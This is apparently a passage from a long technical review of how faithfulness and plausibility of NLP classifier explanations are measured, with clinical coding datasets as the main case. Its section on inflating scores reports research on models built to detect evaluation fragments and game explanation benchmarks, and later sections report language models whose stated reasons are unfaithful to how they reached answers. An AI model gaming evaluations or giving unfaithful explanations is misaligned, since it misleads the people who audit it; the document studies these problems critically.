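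The size of the problem depends on how the researcher removes words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods by deleting random words and measuring the remaining accuracy. The best methods were replacing the words with placeholders and stopping the network from attending to them. Cutting the words out, as Carton and colleagues did, was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method for RoBERTa on film-review snippets. Replacing each deleted word's numerical representation with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse for BERT.

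### Retraining and its costs

Retraining on inputs with parts deleted makes the test inputs resemble the training data. Hooker and colleagues delete the supposedly important parts from all training and test examples, train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions, the deleted parts were probably informative.

Metzner and colleagues removed the highlights from the training reports but left the test reports whole. Removing them from both sets would show how well a model can classify a report without the highlighted text, as well as how well it can learn without it.

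But a retrained model is no longer the model that needed explaining. An artificial example in the same paper illustrates the problem. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. Deleting the other twelve quickly ruined a fixed model but did no harm to a retrained one, which they take as a point in favour of retraining. However, all 16 features share the same noise, and the formula for the data implies that the fixed model uses the twelve uninformative features to cancel it, so it did rely on them. Retraining correctly showed that the data contain enough information without those features, but it didn't show whether the fixed model used them.

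Redundancy is another problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is deleted. Hooker and colleagues suggest deleting more and more of the input and looking for a sudden drop. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since they trained five networks for every combination of attribution method and share of pixels removed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) add in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining can leak the correct label. With human rationales, the gaps left by deletion could help a model guess the label, much as the amount of highlighted text does in E-SNLI.

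The shape of the deleted region also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo retrained networks on bird photographs with half of each image deleted. The networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Blurring an attribution method's output, which cannot add information about the model, improved the method's score in 76 of 81 comparisons. If text behaves similarly, a continuous human highlight could score higher than an attribution method's scattered words just because it is continuous.

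### Training with masked copies

The alternative is to train the model on incomplete texts before testing it. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text that kept only 5% to 50% of its words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice between placeholders, cutting and the other removal methods made almost no difference.

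The faithfulness scores changed a good deal. For explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset Hase and colleagues report. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points out of 100. They think that unfamiliar texts make it easy to find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme. Their search selected words for that effect, but human annotators don't, so the scores of human rationales might change less.

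Madsen and colleagues use a more general method. They mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. They found no loss of accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets, two of them built from hospital records. A statistical test no longer flagged masked texts as unlike the model's training data, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger of their two models sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks.

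Their results also cast doubt on the empty text as a baseline. With every word masked, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always picking the most common class, but ordinarily trained RoBERTa models did worse. Normalisation divides by a number that depends on the model's response to an empty text, and that response may be as arbitrary as the responses normalisation is supposed to put in context.

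Masked training lets a researcher test the same model that a hospital uses, but only if the hospital agrees to use a model trained this way. It cannot be applied to a classifier that must stay as it is. As a compromise, *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model for the evaluation to reduce the mismatch between training inputs and masked ones. It reports better assessments of explanations than earlier methods on several kinds of data, but the scores describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

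Clinical researchers still use deletion tests. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies one to a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts, masking the most important words and then restoring them to see whether the prediction recovers. It ranks the words in two ways, by how strongly they favour dementia and by how strongly they influence the prediction in either direction. This distinction also matters for human rationales, because annotators normally mark only words that favour the label. If the deleted passage also contains words that count against the label, the effects of deleting the two kinds of words can partly cancel.

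### Inflating the scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model's scores can rise greatly while its predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. They trained a detector to tell whole documents from explanations and complements (the text left after the explanation is deleted), which is easy because cut-up texts look so different. Their system returns the original model's prediction for a whole document, complete confidence in the predicted class for an explanation alone, and no confidence in that class for a complement.

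On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score stayed at 92.4. Even randomly highlighted words reached 0.65, whereas the best method scored 0.38 without inflation. Sufficiency barely changed because the original model was already 86% confident on average when given only the explanation. With the explanation removed, it was still 78% confident, which left far more room to inflate comprehensiveness.

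The experiment matters even if no one suspects a cancer registry of building such a system, because it shows that the scores depend only loosely on how a model classifies whole reports. Two models can agree on every whole report and differ completely on fragments, so interpreting a deletion score always requires assuming that the model treats fragments much as it treats reports. Hsia and colleagues doubt that retraining or masked training fully fixes this, since training a model on cut-up texts does not by itself show that the scores measure anything useful.

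They also found that two simple codes get the best possible scores from the independent evaluator that Jethani and colleagues had proposed for catching selectors that pass on the answer in code. The single-pixel system's poor scores are still good evidence that it uses a code, but good scores do not prove that a selector uses none.

A similar caution applies to methods that optimise the scores directly without trying to game them. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, then extracted rationales with two methods. One searches for a short set of words both sufficient and comprehensive for the model. The extracted rationales had strong normalised scores, as expected from such a search, but differed substantially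 from the reasons legal experts gave.

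## Comparing the model's highlights with the expert's

Deletion tests measure how the model's output changes when the words the expert highlighted are removed or kept. Researchers also use an attribution method to highlight the words that seem to have influenced the model, then check how closely those highlights match the expert's. This agreement measures plausibility. It is also evidence about what the model used, but only to the extent that the attribution method is accurate.

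### Scoring the overlap

Token matching counts the words that two highlights share. In the invented pathology report, the expert highlighted ten words, from "metastatic" to "colon". Suppose an attribution method highlights "primary tumour in the colon" in the diagnosis and also the word "colon" in "colon surgery". Five of its six words lie inside the expert's highlight, so precision is 83%. Those five are half of the expert's ten words, so recall is 50%. F1 combines the two:

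F1 = 2 × shared words / (model's words + expert's words) = 10 / 16 = 0.625

Span matching treats each continuous highlight as a unit and counts it as correct only if it starts and ends where the expert's does. Neither of the method's two highlights meets this condition, so span F1 is 0, although a pathologist would probably accept "primary tumour in the colon" as a good reason for the label.

Both scores also have a position-independent version, which ignores where words appear and counts repeated wording once. The method's six words include five distinct ones, all of which the expert marked, so token F1 rises to 10/15, or 0.667. This version suits documents with a lot of repetition, but it gives credit for matching "the" or "of" anywhere in the text.

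### Two sets of annotated hospital notes

The most detailed clinical comparisons come from medical coding. When a patient leaves hospital, coders read the notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. A note usually receives a dozen or more codes, and a coding model has to highlight the evidence for each one separately.

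MDACE, a dataset that Cheng and colleagues published in 2023, covers 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) describes how two teams of professional coders highlighted the evidence. One team marked only enough to justify each code, and the other marked all of it, so the first team's highlights should lie inside the second's. Of the 331 codes that both teams gave to the same document, only 55 had highlights where one set was a strict subset of the other. This count excludes cases where the teams marked identical words, but it is still low.

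Some MDACE highlights do not justify their code when read alone. In a sentence about a patient who had smoked for seven years, one coder marked only "in the distant past" as evidence for a history of nicotine dependence. A model that highlighted only "smoked" would score zero on this example.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) criticise MDACE on two other grounds in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, published at EACL in 2026. MDACE's coders often marked only one mention of a condition that the note repeats. They also coded the notes afresh, and on average only 37% of the codes overlap with the original ones. Of the eight codes that PLM-ICD, a coding model trained on the original codes, ranked highest for each of these admissions, 78% matched the original coding but only 55% matched MDACE's.

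Li and colleagues therefore built RD-IV-10, which contains 150 discharge summaries from the newer MIMIC-IV database and keeps the codes the hospital assigned. An annotator with a medical degree marked all the text that supported each code, including indirect evidence such as medication. Each note has 36 highlights on average, compared with 14 in MDACE, and the highlights are more than twice as long.

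A second medically trained annotator checked some of the codes in 13 of the notes. The second annotator marked about 80% of the words the first had marked, but marked far more words overall, and the first had marked only 44% of the second's words. Their token F1 was 53% and their span F1 was 32%, so a model could produce highlights as good as a person's and still score far below 100%.

The annotations also contain some doubtful evidence. For the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, they include aspirin and Plavix, which prevent clots in a different way and have their own codes. Li and colleagues use Plavix elsewhere as evidence for the antiplatelet code.

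The annotators found no supporting text for 199 of the 2,422 codes assigned to these notes. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to mistakes in the original coding. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) reports a larger share from an automated search of MIMIC-IV, which found no evidence for 20.6% of code assignments. If a model predicts a code that has no supporting text, its prediction may match the assigned code, but there is no expert highlight to compare with its own.

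### What three coding models attended to

Li and colleagues compared three coding models of increasing sophistication. CAML uses a convolutional network, which reads short runs of words, LAAT uses an LSTM, and PLM-ICD uses a transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text. All three finish with an attention layer that has separate weights for each code. PLM-ICD first turns each token into a representation, *h*, then builds a summary of the note for each code:

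summary for the code = Σ (attention weight of token *j*) × *h*(*j*)

The model compares this summary with a learned vector for the code to compute the code's probability. Li and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the largest weights as the model's highlight.

To test these highlights for sufficiency, they measured the relative loss in precision instead of the change in probability. Precision is the share of a model's top-ranked codes that are right. PLM-ICD lost 10% of its precision on a dataset limited to the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set of codes. The selected tokens make up only 11% to 16% of the text, so they contain much of the information needed to predict the codes.

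Deleting the most-attended tokens harmed PLM-ICD less than it harmed LAAT. On the older MIMIC-III data, it also harmed PLM-ICD less than it harmed CAML. Li and colleagues think pretraining helps PLM-ICD extract information from the remaining text. That would fit the way clinical notes repeat the same condition in several sections.

The same 200-token highlights agreed poorly with the expert's. The table shows position-independent scores for the 64 of 150 notes that also had highlights from entity linking, which marks direct mentions of a condition by matching them to a medical dictionary.

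| Source of the highlights | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, 200 tokens | 3.5% | 43.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| LAAT, 200 tokens | 3.9% | 50.4% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| PLM-ICD, 200 tokens | 4.8% | 56.4% | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Entity linking | 8.9% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.9% | 72.3% | 26.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 24.4% | 62.0% | 35.0% | 21.5% |
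| Gemini 2 Flash | 26.7% | 61.9% | 37.3% | 24.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the coding models' highlights do not align with human explanations, and they describe PLM-ICD's highlights in one note as randomly distributed. PLM-ICD's recall suggests a milder conclusion, because its highlights contained 56% of the expert's wording, almost as much as Gemini 2 Flash's. Nearly all of the difference between the two models' F1 scores comes from precision.

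### What the 200-token cut-off does

The counts behind the table imply that Li and colleagues selected about 200 tokens per code, not per note. The expert marked about 13 tokens per code in RD-IV-10. A highlight fifteen times as long as the expert's must have low precision, however the model ranks the words.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. PLM-ICD's highlights contained 120,777 tokens by the position-independent count, and the expert's contained 10,269. If the model's highlights had included every one of the expert's tokens, F1 would have been

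2 × 10,269 / (120,777 + 10,269) = 15.7%

With highlights of that size, the highest possible score was 15.7%, so 8.8% looks considerably better than it would if 100% were possible. The same calculation gives Gemini 2 Flash a maximum of 60%, because it marked much less text.

Li and colleagues also report scores for shorter highlights in a separate comparison on the 50 most common codes. PLM-ICD's token F1 was 5.6% when it highlighted 200 tokens and 12.2% when it highlighted 50, with the same model and the same expert highlights.

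Recall should also be compared with a baseline, because a long highlight will contain some of the expert's words by chance. When Li and colleagues required the positions to match, PLM-ICD's 200 tokens included 32% of the expert's. A random selection of 11% to 16% of the text would include about the same share of them. Recall from the model's attention was therefore two to three times the chance rate, which is a real but modest association.

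Good sufficiency and poor overlap can occur together here. Suppose a dozen of the 200 tokens, including the name of the disease, produce nearly all of the prediction and the rest add little. Sufficiency would be high because the extra words do little harm, but F1 would be low because each of them counts as an error. The experiment cannot show whether the model relied on those extra words or merely gave them small attention weights.

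Sparse annotation lowers precision in a similar way. If a note mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked it once, a model that highlights all four mentions has a precision of 25% when positions must match. Beckh and colleagues found that models often highlight such repetitions. Position-independent matching removes this penalty for identical wording, but the model is still penalized for highlighting the abbreviation "HTN" or a blood-pressure drug that the coder left unmarked.

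### Why Gemini's highlights cannot explain PLM-ICD

Gemini 2 Flash is a general language model from Google. For each code, Li and colleagues gave it the note, the code and its description, and asked it to copy out the words, phrases or sentences related to the code. The human annotators had much the same task, since they also received the codes in advance. PLM-ICD's attention weights, by contrast, are a by-product of deciding which codes apply, which Gemini did not have to do.

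Gemini's highlights therefore show where another model finds evidence for a code. PLM-ICD may have used the same evidence or something quite different, and Gemini's highlights would be the same either way. A researcher could check by deleting the text Gemini highlighted from the notes and running PLM-ICD again, but Li and colleagues tested faithfulness only for the attention-based highlights.

Gemini's score also depends on how closely its highlights follow the annotators' habits. For the five most common codes, Li and colleagues added examples of human highlights from five notes to the instructions. On the remaining notes, Gemini's token F1 for hypertension rose from 32% to 66%. Its recall was already 93% and barely changed, while its precision rose from 20% to 51%. The examples mainly led Gemini to mark less text around evidence it had already found.

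How strictly the model's phrases are matched to the note matters almost as much. Language models do not always copy text exactly, so Li and colleagues wrote a program to locate each generated phrase in the note. In a separate run, token F1 was 21% when they kept every phrase, however poor the match, and 41% when they kept only perfect matches.

People may also accept many highlights they would not have made themselves. In *From Documents to Spans*, human evaluators judged 97% of 4,645 highlighted passages to be plausible evidence for their codes. A language model had already removed passages it classified as implausible, so the figure is inflated. Even so, asking people whether a highlight is acceptable can give a far higher score than comparing it with someone else's highlight.

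### A model trained to find the evidence

Li and colleagues then used Gemini's highlights to train a different kind of coding model on 5,000 notes. This model predicts codes by finding and labelling the passages that support them, much as a name-recognition program labels people and places. The table compares it with a PLM-ICD model trained on the smaller dataset, using a 50-token cut-off for PLM-ICD's highlights. All scores are for the 50 most common codes.

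| Model | Coding macro F1 | Coding micro F1 | Token F1 with expert | Span F1 with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 61.1% | 68.2% | 12.0% | 4.3% |
| Span-finding model | 53.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Not applicable | Not applicable | 31.4% | 23.0% |

The span-finding model's highlights matched the expert's much more closely than PLM-ICD's did. Its span F1 was also higher than that of Gemini, which had supplied its training examples. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemini misses some passages at random, while a model trained on thousands of its highlights learns the general pattern and applies it consistently.

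The paper describes the drop in macro F1 as a trade-off between coding performance and plausibility. But micro F1, which counts every code assignment equally and therefore depends mostly on common codes, fell by only 0.4 points, so the loss must have been mainly on the less common of the 50 codes. The model also found more of the correct codes than PLM-ICD (76% against 69%) but assigned more wrong ones.

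The model's highlights are more closely tied to its predictions than attention weights are, because it cannot assign a code without marking a passage. Its choice of passage may still depend on text outside that passage, as it can in the select-then-predict models discussed earlier. Since the model learned to imitate highlights, its high overlap with the expert's is not evidence that an ordinary coding model relies on the same words.

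### Different methods give different highlights

The low overlap of PLM-ICD's attention may be due to the attribution method rather than the model. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, tested this by applying several attribution methods to the same models. They used a slightly modified version of PLM-ICD and compared its highlights with those of the MDACE coders in 61 discharge summaries. They counted a token as highlighted if its score exceeded a threshold, chosen to maximise F1 on a separate set of notes, rather than highlighting a fixed number of tokens.

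With this cut-off, attention alone reached a token F1 of 36.6%, about the same as Gemini's score in the other study. The datasets, codes and matching rules differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, and the cut-off may not explain the whole difference from 8.8%. Still, attention in this kind of model is far from random, since even the five most-attended tokens per code contained 40% of the tokens that the coders had marked.

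Three gradient methods scored between 31% and 32%. Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and gradients tended to make different mistakes, so they multiplied the two scores for each token. A token then ranks highly only if both methods give it a high score. This combination, which they call AttInGrad, reached 41.5% and also did better than attention on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

All these highlights came from the same trained models, so the ten-point difference between gradients and AttInGrad reflects only the choice of method. A researcher who used only one method could easily have mistaken its score for a fact about the model.

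Beckh and colleagues used AttInGrad with models from this study to ask whether a highlight would lead a coder to the right place. The best model highlighted at least one of the expert's tokens in roughly 80% of cases. In the cases with no shared token, they judged that about half of the model's highlights expressed the same thing as the expert's, often because the model had marked another mention of it.

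The 80% figure needs two qualifications. Beckh and colleagues chose the model from ten training runs for its good explanations. They also scored highlights for every code the coders had assigned, including the 36% that the model failed to predict. An attribution method can still calculate word scores for those codes, but overlap between the scores and the expert's highlight is not evidence that the model predicted a code for a good reason, because it did not predict the code.

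### Can attention explain a prediction?

Researchers had argued over attention well before these studies. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often disagree with gradient scores, and that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term, and that a fair test has to consider the rest of the model as well as the weights.

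Edin and colleagues describe how attention could mislead in medical coding. Each token's representation also contains information from the surrounding text, so a comma's representation may encode that the patient has hypertension. If the last layer takes this information from the comma's representation, the comma receives the large attention weight, even though the information came from the word "hypertension".

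Their data support this account. Attention often gave high scores to tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks. These make up 32% of the tokens in the test notes but only 6% of the tokens the coders highlighted. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2% and hardly changed the F1 of a gradient method.

Nothing in training controls where the model stores such information, so the location can change between training runs. Across ten runs that differed only in their random starting point, the F1 of attention had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the gradient method. Runs with more attention on punctuation agreed less with the coders and had lower comprehensiveness. This architecture's coding performance varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so much of the variation in overlap probably comes from the attention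 weights rather than models using different evidence.

Edin and colleagues suspect that training attention to match human highlights mainly corrects this misplacement, because the training increased attention's overlap with the highlights but barely changed the overlap for gradients. The same kind of error could affect the attention overlap that Metzner and colleagues measured in pathology reports.

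Gradient methods are not a reliable standard either. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish which features their models relied on, because doing so would require the perfect attribution method they were trying to develop. Their deletion scores are useful for ranking attribution methods within one model, but comparing scores across differently trained models raises the problem of scale that Edin's other paper describes.

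### Language models that highlight their own reasons

A general language model can classify a text and then be asked which words led to its answer. This requires no access to the model's internal calculations, so it suits commercial models that outsiders can only query. But the model generates the highlight as new text, which need not draw on the calculation that produced the label. It can also justify a label by finding good evidence for it, as Gemini did with the hospital's codes.

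Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such highlights with human rationales for sentiment classification in English, Danish and Italian, and for detecting signs of forced labour. A later version of the study added claim verification. They also applied an attribution method that traces a prediction back through the network's layers. The models' own highlights were more plausible than the attribution method's, meaning that they agreed more closely with the human rationales, but they were only about as faithful. An evaluation based on overlap alone would therefore have overstated their advantage.

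*Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and reached a similar result. The models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully reflect how the models reached their answers. The study included highlights and counterfactual explanations, in which a model describes how the text would have to differ for its answer to change.

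Two clinical studies from 2026 offer similar evidence, although they deal with medical reasoning rather than classifying notes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested closed commercial models by blanking out steps in their written reasoning. Many of the steps the models cited seemed not to have caused the answer. The paper treats this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof, because the markers that replaced the steps might themselves affect a model. It recommends repeating the test with neutral placeholders.

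*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Correct answers often came with less causally faithful explanations than wrong answers did. A correct answer therefore doesn't justify trusting the explanation, but the models did not necessarily have worse reasons when they were right. An easy question may contain several clues to the answer, and removing the one the model cited would then change little. Redundant clues lower the measured comprehensiveness of human rationales in the same way.

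### What high and low overlap can show

An overlap score compares the expert's highlight with the output of an attribution method. Determining whether the model used the expert's words also requires comparing the method's output with what the model used. Each comparison can show a match or a mismatch, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The method identifies what the model used | The method gets it wrong |
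|---|---|---|
| **The model used the expert's words** | High overlap | Low overlap, for example if attention falls on a comma that carries the information |
| **The model used other words** | Low overlap | High overlap is possible, for example if the method favours any disease name |

High overlap makes it more likely that the model used the expert's words, especially if several methods with different weaknesses agree and the overlap is well above what random words would give. Random medical terms from the same note would be a stricter baseline, since a method that mostly highlights medical vocabulary would easily beat random words. Even then, the researcher should delete the shared words and check that the prediction changes. If the prediction does not change, the method may have picked the wrong words, or the note may repeat the evidence elsewhere.

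A model whose highlights overlap heavily with the expert's may also rely on other words. For example, it could rely mostly on the diagnosis and partly on the hospital's standard phrases. An attribution method that highlights only the few highest-scoring words would then mark only the diagnosis, and the overlap with the expert's highlights would be nearly perfect.

Low overlap can have several causes unrelated to which words the model uses. The cut-off may count too many words as highlighted, the expert may have marked only one of four mentions, or the method may have attributed a word's information to the punctuation next to it. Before drawing conclusions about the model, a researcher should vary the cut-off, count equivalent wording as a match and try another method. If overlap stays low, the model probably uses words that the expert did not mark.

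Those words may still be good evidence. Beckh and colleagues found models that highlighted a blood-pressure drug along with "hypertension", and "anxiety" along with "depression". A drug can indicate a disease, but doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition, and anxiety often accompanies depression without being evidence of it. Overlap scores, like deletion scores, cannot show whether a highlighted word is good evidence.

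Wrong predictions need explaining too, but current coding studies cannot measure overlap for one important kind of mistake. When a model assigns a code that the patient should not have, the experts have marked no evidence to compare with the model's highlights. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many such codes they left out.

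## Artifacts and spurious correlations as the explanation

Words that a classifier relies on but the expert did not highlight may be artifacts, as Metzner and colleagues conjectured about their pathology reports. They may also be good evidence, which the expert saw no need to mark. Blaming an artifact therefore requires showing that the feature predicts the label in the data, that this model's predictions depend on it, and that it is irrelevant to the label in the task itself. Research on artifacts began with studies of datasets, and researchers have often taken a predictive feature in the data as proof that models use it.

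### Predicting the label from text that should not reveal it

In a partial-input test, researchers train a model on a part of each text that should not be enough to determine the label. If the model does clearly better than guessing, that part must contain some cue to the label.

The best-known case is SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs to which E-SNLI adds highlights. Crowd workers were given a sentence (the premise) and wrote three others (hypotheses): one that follows from the premise, one that contradicts it and one that may or may not be true. Nobody should be able to tell which is which without the premise. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers'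 writing habits had given away the labels. For a contradiction, many added a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

MedNLI applies the same method to medicine. Physicians wrote the hypotheses, and the premises came from medical histories in MIMIC-III. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018) reported that a classifier scored 61.9% without the premises. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) got 62.6% on the test set, where guessing would give 33.3%, and then looked for the physicians' writing habits that could explain the score.

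| Physicians' habit | Most common label for such pairs | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin | Follows from the premise | 45.2% |
| Suggest a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose for a confused patient | May or may not be true | 57.8% |
| Deny the problem or report a normal finding | Contradicts the premise | 83.8% |

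Herlihy and Rudinger also separated out the pairs that were easy for simple classifiers. On the difficult test pairs that remained, the hypothesis-only classifier scored only 40%, against 37% for always choosing the most common label. Part of this drop is expected, since the filter removed pairs because they were easy to classify. More surprisingly, the same simple classifier did worse on the full test set when it also received the premises, scoring 51%. It treats a pair as one unordered collection of words, so it cannot compare the two sentences. Its results therefore show that MedNLI contains cues, but they are poor evidence of what a stronger model would do with them.

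Pathology reports are unlikely to contain this kind of cue, because a pathologist writes the report before any registrar codes it, whereas MedNLI's physicians knew the label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Artifacts in reports would have to come from where and how hospitals produce them. Invented training texts may contain such cues, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that language models also leave them when asked to write hypotheses to fit a label.

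### Could use it, or does use it?

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that also received the premises. The most accurate scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, but 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder to understand. The 72.7% is also far more than a model could get from the hypothesis cues alone.

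Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether the models relied only on the hypothesis. They took pairs that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model had labelled correctly and rewrote only the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara. A model that depended only on the hypothesis would keep predicting the original label.

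RoBERTa got between 75% and 90% of the edited examples right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, so it was clearly using the context. When an edit changed the label from "neutral" to "follows", it was right only 42% of the time, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%. A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models trained on full inputs still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

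A dataset can still contain artifacts when a model given only part of the input does poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples of trivial patterns that are visible only in the whole input, such as a particular word in the premise paired with a particular word in the hypothesis. Distinguishing between a cue's presence in the data and a model's use of it is now standard. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), for example, studies models that look for the error in a record of an AI agent's steps. It moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in a model's answer must come from the cue.

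For pathology reports, the obvious partial-input test would be to train a model on the laboratory headers alone. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* ran a similar test on brain scans. A model given only the name of the scan site diagnosed ADHD with 66.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for a model that used the scans. For autism, the figures were 55.0% and 64.3%. The near-tie for ADHD is a good reason to suspect that the scan model relied on differences between sites, but it could have reached the same accuracy from anatomy. One way to check is to test it on a sample with equal numbers of patients and healthy people from every site, where knowing the site would not help.

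### Reducing a text to one or two words

Input reduction seems to offer a more direct view of a trained model. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed words that mattered little to the prediction, as long as the prediction stayed the same. On average, 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained on SNLI, and 2.3 words of the question remained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. One SQuAD question, which asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on, shrank to the word "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

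People could not do the same. Their score on the SQuAD questions fell from 81% to 32%, and when they had to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they picked the reduced one only 54% of the time.

The procedure searches through many shortened versions for one that preserves the answer, so it is likely to find some odd fragment that works. The survival of "did" therefore doesn't show that the model only ever needed that word. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training never taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts, the SQuAD questions then kept five words on average, while accuracy on complete questions stayed about the same. The length of the fragment therefore depends heavily on how a model treats fragments, which is the same difficulty that affects deletion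 tests. If only the name of a clinic survives from a pathology report, the name is worth testing, but its survival doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

### Is every telltale word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view of what counts as an artifact. They argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should reveal the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not", and a competent reader would wait for the context. With two equally common labels, their condition for every word is

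p(label | word) = 0.5

They also show how easily data collection breaks this condition. Suppose that half the reviews containing "amazing" are negative, but that whoever collects them rejects such a negative review with probability *r* and draws another. The share of positive reviews among those with the word becomes

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.2, the share is 0.556. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring it back to 0.5, and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure the evidence for an imbalance with

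z = (observed share − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs. A share of 0.556 gives a z of 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, but 11.1 after 10,000. A large dataset will therefore contain many statistically certain "artifacts" that are individually weak.

Models pick up some of these weak links. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI inputs of a single word. On average, it assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words most strongly linked to that label than for the words least linked to it. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

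By this standard, the word "colon" would be an artifact in a pathology report labelled "colon". Gardner and colleagues would not object to a registry using it, since they accept that such correlations are useful when the aim is accurate classification rather than testing language understanding. But their definition cannot distinguish the word "colon" from the name of the clinic.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes words that merely predict the label from words that would change the correct label if they were replaced. Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Correlations like the one between "pizza" and positive reviews are the troublesome kind. They are also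 more likely to fail elsewhere, because how often people praise pizza varies from place to place much more than the meaning of "amazing" does.

A word can also matter without predicting anything by itself. In a dataset with equal numbers of reviews that read "was great", "wasn't great", "was awful" and "wasn't awful", half of the reviews with any given word are positive, yet changing one word always reverses the sentiment. Counting words therefore cannot establish which ones are spurious, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying them takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the correct label depends on many features that researchers call spurious, so a model should not learn to ignore them.

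### Shortcuts in clinical notes

A model trained on hospital notes can learn many spurious links like the one for "pizza". *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) describes the main mechanism, which it calls confounding by provenance. If some labels are more common at one institution than at another, a model can learn to recognise where a note came from and guess that institution's typical label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) gives the example of an acronym that only one hospital uses. The model's guess goes wrong once the outcome becomes more or less common at that hospital. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also found that making the label equally common across sources in the training data remains a strong remedy.

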